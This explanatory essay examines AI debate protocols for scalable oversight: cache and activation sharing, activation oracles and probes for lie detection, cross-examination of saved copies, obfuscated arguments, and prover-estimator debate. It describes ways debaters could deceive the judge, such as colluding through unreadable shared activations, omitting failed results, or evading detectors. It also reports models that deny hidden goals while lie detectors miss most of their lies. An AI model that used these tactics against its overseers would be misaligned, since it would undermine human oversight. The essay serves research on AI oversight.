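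Developers could now try to give both debaters the same information by having them share either KV caches or hidden states. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) distinguishes the KV cache, a memory that a model builds from its context and consults as it writes, from the hidden states that pass between the model's layers. It notes that deployed systems with several agents exchange only text. Sharing caches is easier between copies of the same model than between different models because, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains, copies can use each other's caches directly.

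To share a cache, the software places Alice's cache in front of Bob's, and he continues as if he had processed her context himself. He would get her documents, tool results and reasoning all at once. If she had recalled the expedited passport service, he would have that fact too, but if neither of them had thought of it, sharing the cache would not supply it.

*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) reports that combining the caches of two cooperating models gave 6.4–14.2% higher average accuracy than individual models achieved, and about 3.1–5.4% higher than exchanging text. No published experiment appears to have tested sharing caches in an adversarial debate.

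Caches also take up a lot of memory. Suppose a model has 36 layers and stores 16 vectors of 128 numbers per layer for each token, with two bytes per number. Each token then takes about 147 kilobytes, and a million-token log takes about 147 gigabytes. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) notes that sending full caches doesn't scale to long contexts. A full cache doesn't help Bob fit a long log into his context either, because the cache covers as many tokens as the text.

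Bob must also be able to tell from the activations that Alice is lying. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The trained models could recover information, such as a secret word, that the other model had learned to deny knowing.

Their success at detecting lies varies greatly. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an oracle on eight models that denied having hidden goals. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, it caught 18 of one model's 282 lies, or 6%, and between 13% and 99% of the other seven models' lies. If one in ten of Alice's statements were a lie, a flag from this oracle would be right about 85% of the time at the best detection rate and 25% at the worst. So lies are not yet trivial to discover, at least with this method. *Telling FIBS* found probes, which are simpler classifiers trained on a model's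 activations, more promising.

The oracle was trained on the original model's activations, not those of the eight modified versions. Training it on the modified versions might help, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that such training can leave an oracle unable to read particular concepts.

If the developer ran the detector and showed the judge the result, the judge would have more than Bob's word that Alice was lying. But a detector's score is weaker evidence than a verified quotation. If the score affected the verdict, training would reward Alice for the lies the detector missed.

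Shared activations could also help the debaters collude against the judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that debaters that are already misaligned could easily do this, and people can't read a cache of activations the way they can read a message. Showing Bob Alice's written reasoning would use fewer resources and let people see what the debaters shared, but it would also give Alice an incentive to mislead Bob in what she writes.

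### Playing both sides

Irving and colleagues also wanted to correct for any advantage from moving first or second. They suggested playing each question twice, with the order reversed, and having the judge decide which debater did better overall, though this doubles what the judge has to read. They also suggested copying komi, the 6.5 extra points that the second player gets in Go, but the judge would then have to give scores instead of naming a winner. Experimenters who assign the answers can also have the debaters swap sides.

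Swapping sides evens out advantages across debates, but it gives neither debater any new information. Suppose Alice has a file that Bob hasn't read, and the honest side wins 90% of debates when she argues for it and 40% when he does. If they each argue for it equally often, the honest side wins 65% on average, and both answers benefit equally from the file. Bob still can't contest what Alice says about the file.

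The judge can at least detect a problem by comparing the two verdicts. If the results are independent, the honest side wins both debates 36% of the time and loses both 6% of the time. A judge who accepts an answer only when it wins both debates will be right in about 86% of the cases where they accept one. In the other 58% of debate pairs, each answer wins once, and the judge learns only that the debater may have mattered more than the answer.

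### Questioning a saved copy of the opponent

Cross-examination makes it harder for Alice to change her story, though it doesn't give Bob her files or reasoning. Cross-examination works as follows under the rules Barnes and colleagues published in 2020.

1. Bob chooses something that Alice said earlier and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
2. The system restores a copy of Alice from just after she made that statement, so the copy knows nothing about the later debate.
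3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. Bob can repeat the question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The question and answer take the place of one of his arguments.

Barnes and colleagues introduced this because dishonest debaters kept changing what they meant by ambiguous phrases. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, so the tub would overflow.

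In this argument, "the iceberg" can mean two things. If it means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the ice is taking up space that the air used to occupy, so no water has to spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step Bob attacks, Alice can say she meant the definition that makes that step true.

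Bob can instead ask a saved copy of Alice whether she meant the ice and air together or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says both, he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If it won't give a clear answer, he can rephrase the question and then show the judge that Alice is being evasive. The copy can't choose the more convenient definition because it doesn't know which step he will attack.

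Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which a debater can at any point erase its opponent's memory of the debate, ask it whether a statement is true or false, and bring the answer back into the debate. In the discussion of the 2020 rules, a commenter pointed out that a debater could stay consistent by always answering "yes". Asking some copies whether the statement is true and others whether it is false would expose this strategy.

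### How the proof gets from PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose a computation takes 2ⁿ steps, with too much data at each step for the judge to read in full, and Alice makes a false claim about the result. An ordinary debate would repeatedly halve the computation, as in the prime-counting debate, with Alice describing the data at each midpoint.

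Because the judge can read so little, Alice's descriptions have to be vague. After a few rounds, many possible midpoints may fit her description of the start and many others may fit her description of the end, even if none fits both. Bob can't show that either half is wrong, because Alice can always choose a midpoint that fits the half he challenges.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice saved at the start of the debate about a single bit of data at a particular step. The copy doesn't know which half he will challenge, so his choice can't affect its answer. In the simplest case, for every bit at every step, the copy gives one answer more than half the time. These answers form a huge table that Alice is effectively committed to, even though nobody has written it down.

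Since Alice's result is false, the table must break the rules of the computation somewhere. Bob keeps choosing the half with the error until he and Alice disagree about a single step involving a few bits. If she gives the same bits as the table, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she changes a bit, Bob can question saved copies of her until one contradicts her.

To choose the correct half each time, Bob has to know where the error in the table is. If *n* is 40, the table covers about 1.1 trillion steps, and the error may be in a single bit, so he can't find it by asking about a few entries. The proof therefore has to assume that copies know each other's answers in advance.

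In the self-prediction experiments, models could not reliably predict much simpler things about their own answers. If Alice has read a file that Bob hasn't, some of her answers may also depend on its contents. The proof of the NEXP result assumes equal knowledge, so the result can't justify using cross-examination as a substitute for it. In a small dispute, such as the one about the iceberg, Bob can just ask Alice.

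The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. MA is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an efficient checker can verify using random numbers. Debaters could already settle those problems by writing out their full arguments and quoting each other.

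### Asking the same question ten times

Repeating a question is an effective way to catch a debater whose story changes. Suppose a dishonest debater's copies each keep to its main story 60% of the time, independently of one another. The probability that at least one of ten copies departs from it is

1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

But honest debaters also make mistakes. If an honest debater's copies each slip 5% of the time, the probability of at least one slip in ten answers is

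1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40.1%.

A dishonest questioner can therefore show the judge a contradiction from an honest opponent in two debates out of five. The judge won't know that the other nine answers may have been consistent.

The table compares three ways of presenting the answers. The last column shows how many times more likely the result is if the debater being questioned is dishonest.

| What the judge sees | Dishonest debater | Honest debater | Ratio |
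|---|---|---|---|
| A contradiction in the only answer requested | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| A contradiction that the questioner picked from ten answers | 99.4% | 40.1% | 2.5 |
| All ten answers, with at least three contradictions | 83.3% | 1.2% | 72 |

A contradiction in a single answer is much better evidence of dishonesty than one picked from ten answers. If the judge initially thinks the debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, a contradiction in a single answer raises the probability of dishonesty to 89%, while one picked from ten raises it to only 71%. A selected contradiction becomes weaker evidence as the number of questions grows. After 50 questions, an honest debater has a 92% chance of having contradicted itself at least once, so almost any questioner could find a contradiction to show the judge.

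The judge could avoid this problem by seeing how many of the ten answers agreed, which would add only a few words to the transcript. But the count would be less useful if the questioner could provoke mistakes. Another commenter on the 2020 rules noted that a debater could ask something so obscure that an honest opponent's copies would probably disagree. If each honest copy then had a 20% chance of answering wrongly, at least one of the ten answers would be wrong 89% of the time, and three or more would be wrong 32% of the time.

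Repeated questions are most useful when Alice has invented something and her copies have to fill in the details. Suppose she claims that an email from the passport office announces a delay, and Bob asks ten copies for its date. They can all read the date if the email is in her context, but they may give different dates if she made it up. She can avoid this by deciding on the date in her private reasoning before she makes the claim, because the saved copies will have that reasoning too. The copies may also all invent the same date, since they often repeat each other's mistakes.

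Cross-examination does less to reveal what Alice has left out. If Bob asks how many settings she tried in her experiment, all ten copies of her may say "one", because they share her aim of winning and can easily tell the same lie. Bob needs the log to prove them wrong.

The rules might also make training unstable. Barnes and colleagues noted that the rules reward a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though the opponent is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Any reasoning that helps teammates match each other also helps their opponents predict them, and teammates who choose at random match only one time in three. Barnes and colleagues thought the game had no equilibrium, so training might never settle on a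 strategy.

Not all newer protocols include cross-examination. Prover-estimator debate, for example, drops even counterarguments. UK AISI lists it as an open problem whether researchers could restore counterarguments, and then add cross-examination, without losing the protocol's protection against arguments whose flaws neither debater can find.

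## Debate protocols built for debaters with unequal abilities or access

Even if Alice and Bob shared every file, log and activation, Bob couldn't refute every false argument, because sometimes both debaters know that a conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step. Newer protocols try to protect the honest debater from such arguments, or from an opponent with far more computing power. They relax the requirement that the debaters have equal abilities, but still assume that both have access to the same facts.

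### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem. In their RSA-2048 example, described earlier, Bob can't say which of Alice's two claims about the factors is false. He can offer his own proof, based on a fast test that shows the number isn't prime. But Alice can reply that one of the proof's steps must be wrong, though she can't tell which.

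The judge therefore sees much the same thing in both cases, because every step the judge checks in Bob's proof is correct, and so is almost every step of Alice's argument. If one of the argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take 950 checks, so the debate would save the judge hardly any work.

Reading Alice's activations wouldn't help Bob, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. She can build such an argument by picking a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then defends that claim in the same way, and keeps going. Eventually she is either defending something true or has assumed enough false things to support almost any answer.

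Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a debate. Bob might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking his proof, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence in his case. But as far as they could tell, people could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, and those arguments had no similar feature that would expose them.

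### Letting the dishonest debater have more computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step of her computation. In its simplest protocol, Bob then names one bad step for the judge to check, as in the logic-gate debate described earlier.

If the computation has T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, or roughly 20 million for a computation of a million steps. Human judges answer a fixed number of questions, however large T is. The dishonest debater may have unlimited time, but if that is Alice, the extra time doesn't help her, because Bob can redo the computation, compare it with hers and point to the first difference. Each step is small enough for a person to judge, so she can't hide an error in a step that only she can understand.

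This improves on the 2018 theorem, which gave both debaters unlimited computing power. But Alice has to produce the whole argument in a form that people could check. If she wrote a large program, for example, she would need to document how and why every piece works.

### Who may consult the oracle

Many steps in such a computation depend on an oracle, which is something outside the computation that answers a question in one step without showing how it reached the answer. In the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the oracle mainly represents human judgement, but it can also represent search results, sensor readings or the output of other software. Alice, Bob and the judge may all consult the same oracle.

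The judge consults the oracle by having a person answer the question, while a debater predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in training. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because, she says, three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, people examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

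The judge upholds Bob's objection if her figure is off by at least 1/(4*d*), where *d* is about 150 times the sensitivity *K* described earlier. If *K* is 1, the threshold is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. To use the protocol fully, Bob must predict human judgement with almost that precision.

The shared oracle is also part of the reason for having two debaters. Without an oracle, a single prover can convince a weak judge of anything in PSPACE, but the proof of this result relies on rewriting the computation as polynomials, which nobody can do with a person's judgement. A result relativises if it stays true when everyone gains access to the same oracle. The PSPACE theorem for debate relativises, unlike the one for a single prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that UK AISI's alignment team considers relativising essential for any such result to matter to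 AI safety.

But relativising only covers facts that everyone can look up. Two copies of a model can both predict an oracle for human judgement because they have learned the same things about people, whereas Bob can't predict a sensor reading that only Alice has seen.

### Giving Alice an oracle of her own

A private fact is like a second oracle, P, that only Alice can consult. Suppose P is the log of her 40 experiments, and in one step of her argument she falsely claims that setting 7 succeeded. Bob redoes her computation as before, but he can't tell that this step is false because he has nothing to compare her entry with. The proof that a lying debater loses depends on him finding that step.

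If the judge can consult P, Bob should object anyway, since he loses the debate if he says nothing. If Alice's argument uses only one entry from the log, he can name that entry, and the judge will catch the lie even though Bob didn't know it was one. If her argument uses 40 entries and one is false, he has a 1 in 40 chance of naming the false one.

If the judge can't consult P either, the judge can't resolve the objection, as in the earlier dispute about a bit that only Alice knew. This also hurts honest debaters, because a dishonest Bob could dispute a true entry and Alice couldn't confirm it.

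The theorem holds against opponents with any amount of computing time, but every opponent has the same oracle as Bob, so it doesn't cover debaters with unequal access.

Small differences between the debaters' beliefs about the oracle might be tolerable. If *K* is 5 and Bob's probabilities for the oracle's answers are all within one percentage point of the truth, his probability for the final result will be within five points. But if he is certain of the wrong answer about a decisive entry, he is off by 100 points, and the bound no longer limits his error on the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold if the debaters had only an approximately correct oracle.

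The gap matters most after training, when the developer no longer asks people to judge and instead trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects. If Bob can't read the log, he has no basis for choosing when to object.

Chen and colleagues remove Bob because they doubt that two AI models will be equally able and that one will be truthful. Their main protocols use a single prover and work when the result is robust, meaning it doesn't change if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. The judge can then check a random sample of those answers. If changing the result would require at least 5% of the answers to be false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of exposing a lie.

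The method uses only one debater, so it doesn't depend on two debaters having the same knowledge. But the judge still has to consult the oracle, so the method can't verify a log that only Alice can open. It also doesn't suit fragile claims, such as the claim that every test in a log passed, which a single failure would make false. For much the same reason, no single-prover method can efficiently handle every computation with an oracle, according to a proof cited by Chen and colleagues.

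### How prover-estimator debate works

Writing out a complete argument is often impractical. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking a claim into parts and following only one of them. Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. The debate runs as follows under the rules as revised in July 2026.

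1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the claim at issue is true.
2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

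Alice is rewarded for catching Bob in an inconsistency, and Bob loses whatever she gains. Suppose he gave a claim a probability of 0.9, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply only 0.6. On average, Alice gains 0.3 if she said 0.9 was too high and loses 0.3 if she said it was too low. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities. Alice also receives an initial reward if her original answer matches one drawn at random according to Bob's first probability.

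This changes what happens with the factors of a large number. Alice divides the range containing the smaller factor into ten intervals. For each one, she claims that the factor is not in it. Bob can't tell which claim is false, so he gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice says that one of these probabilities is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

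### Stability and the estimator's workload

An honest Alice needs an argument that isn't too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the main claim has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. The earlier argument, which uses the claim that two thirds of a field's papers support a statement to show that a majority do, has a ρ of 4. A proof in which all 20 steps must be correct has a ρ of 20, since a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to 20%. The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to a mistake in the main theorem that the 2026 revision corrected.

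The payments grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest Alice who finally exposes Bob recovers more than she lost earlier. But this makes the reward for a correct answer small. After *d* rounds of breaking claims into parts, a useful training signal requires on the order of ρ^*d* debates. For five rounds, that means about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 3.2 million if ρ is 20, and the latter is no better than picking one of 20 subclaims at random each round.

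On questions where Alice has only unstable arguments, Bob can defeat her by doubting many subclaims slightly, even when she is right. Debaters still gain nothing by lying, so this makes the protocol less useful but no less safe. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the protocol returns no answer to such questions, so it would be of little use if they were common.

The proof also needs Bob to do somewhat more work than Alice. He has to produce probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth, and the bound on the size of the circuit that does this is proportional to

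*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²

where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, *n* the length of the input and η the error the developer will accept. Going from two subclaims to ten multiplies this by about 84 million, so *q* has to stay small. UK AISI lists reducing the bound as an open problem. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method of constructing him uses the true answers at every stage, which nobody would have in practice.

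Each part of Bob's circuit may query what Alice would say, so the proof gives Bob access to Alice herself, including anything that affects her answers.

### What Barnes and Irving said it solves

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the first version online, and Beth Barnes replied. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The difficulty had always been to accept long, fragile arguments that are honest while rejecting similar ones that aren't. A judge who only needs to avoid being fooled can ignore every argument that might be obfuscated.

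Irving agreed with Barnes's first assessment. The summary had already acknowledged that nobody knows whether most questions have stable arguments. Their views were closer than the paper's title suggests, because the protocol stops Alice from benefiting from an obfuscated lie but can also reject an honest argument even when she understands every step.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory concerns debaters with the same abilities, such as two copies of a model, and conceded that the team had worked with this assumption for so long that they hadn't stated it. Irving thought that if Bob can read Alice's thoughts or context and the two are similar, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. This no longer holds if she is a very different or stronger model. Any result of this kind needs some guarantee that "B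 knows what A knows."

### An estimator who hasn't seen the log

Suppose 70% of research reports like Alice's are sound, and only she has the logs that show which ones are. In the shortest version of the protocol, Alice calls a report sound or unsound, Bob states a probability that it is sound, Alice says whether his figure is too high or too low, and a person opens the log. Without the log, Bob's best-calibrated estimate is 0.7 for every report.

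The table shows Alice's average first payment as a share of the maximum.

| What Alice does | Bob has the log | Bob knows only the 70% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Always says "sound" | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Alice earns more by being honest when Bob has the log, but when he lacks it, the first payment rewards her for agreeing with his guess. The last payment doesn't correct this, because the rules don't require her later statements to match her first answer. She can call every report sound, then truthfully tell Bob that 0.7 is too high or too low, and collect an average of 0.42 in the last round, the same as an honest Alice would.

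In this small example, the developer could fix the problem by requiring her to stay consistent with her first answer. If she called an unsound report sound, she would then have to say that 0.7 was too low, and anyone who checked the log would see that this was false. Her average last payment would fall to zero. This works only if somebody can open the log. Otherwise only the first payment is left, which gives her an incentive to lie.

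Bob can't solve this by thinking harder or being less confident. If he said 0.5 every time, Alice would receive the same first payment for either answer. That would remove her reason to lie, but it wouldn't give her a reason to be honest.

Bob would do better if he could question a copy of Alice that still had the log, as the proof allows. The copy would need the log because without it she would know no more than he does. If she answered honestly, he would learn which reports were sound, his estimates would become accurate, and she would receive the full first payment. If she called everything sound, he would learn nothing and she would receive 0.70. This restores the incentives in the table's middle column. Bob would also not have to read the log himself, which may be too long for his context. But somebody would still have to open some of the logs for him to learn how far to trust her answers.

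### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tested the protocol by training small models on questions about long passages from QuALITY. Both debaters had the passage, and each debate began with a claim that a particular answer was correct. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 served as judges in place of a person, judging the final subclaim several times and taking a majority vote.

The training failed in the ways described earlier. Before training, a few debates seemed to have perfectly accurate probabilities, but the estimator had given no valid probability for them, so there was nothing to score.

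However, the experiment is a weak test of the theory. In the proof, Bob can consult Alice many times before he gives a probability, and he responds almost perfectly to whatever she does, whereas Guan and Hou's small estimator only learned from labelled transcripts. They argue that its size alone doesn't explain the failure. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models, and their simpler debates between a proposer and a critic did improve training. Neither experiment gave one debater a fact the other lacked.

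### Counting only what a debater can show

A judge could adopt a much simpler rule and ignore every factual claim that doesn't come with an exhibit. If Alice says that the passport office has announced a delay, she has to produce the email. Bob no longer needs to know that the claim is false or where to find the refutation, because the judge will ignore an invented delay even if Bob stays silent.

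Under the rule, Alice can still choose her exhibits, so she can show the genuine result for setting 23 without mentioning the 39 failures. To prevent this, the judge would have to demand the complete log as the exhibit for any claim about an experiment, and someone would still have to read it.

It also discards true answers. An honest debater who saw a server fail for two seconds can't use that fact if nothing recorded it. More importantly, experts often know things they can't easily prove to others. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can, in reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Their confidence may rest on experience with many similar cases. An AI model could be in the same position. Barnes's comments on the 2025 protocol mention a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing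 translated texts. It might translate a sentence correctly but have no evidence to offer beyond the translation itself.

Lechner and colleagues suspect that AI's main advantage over people will be facts it has learned about the world, not raw computing power. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If they are right, the rule would exclude some of the knowledge that makes an AI adviser useful.

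Whether that is a good trade depends on how often debaters invent things. Suppose that, over many debates, one debater makes 150 decisive claims that the other can't check, of which 100 are true and 50 are invented. Only 60 of the claims, all of them true, come with an exhibit. A judge who accepts everything accepts 100 truths and 50 lies, while a judge who requires exhibits gives up 40 of those truths to avoid all 50 lies. Requiring exhibits is better if accepting a lie does more than 0.8 times as much harm as accepting a truth does good. Training would probably strengthen the case for requiring them, since a judge who accepts unsupported claims rewards debaters for inventing more.

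A track record could recover some of the lost knowledge. If people had independently checked 200 of the model's earlier translations and found 190 correct, the judge could treat that record as an exhibit and give the next translation some weight. This works only if someone has established the right answers to the earlier cases and those cases resemble the new one.
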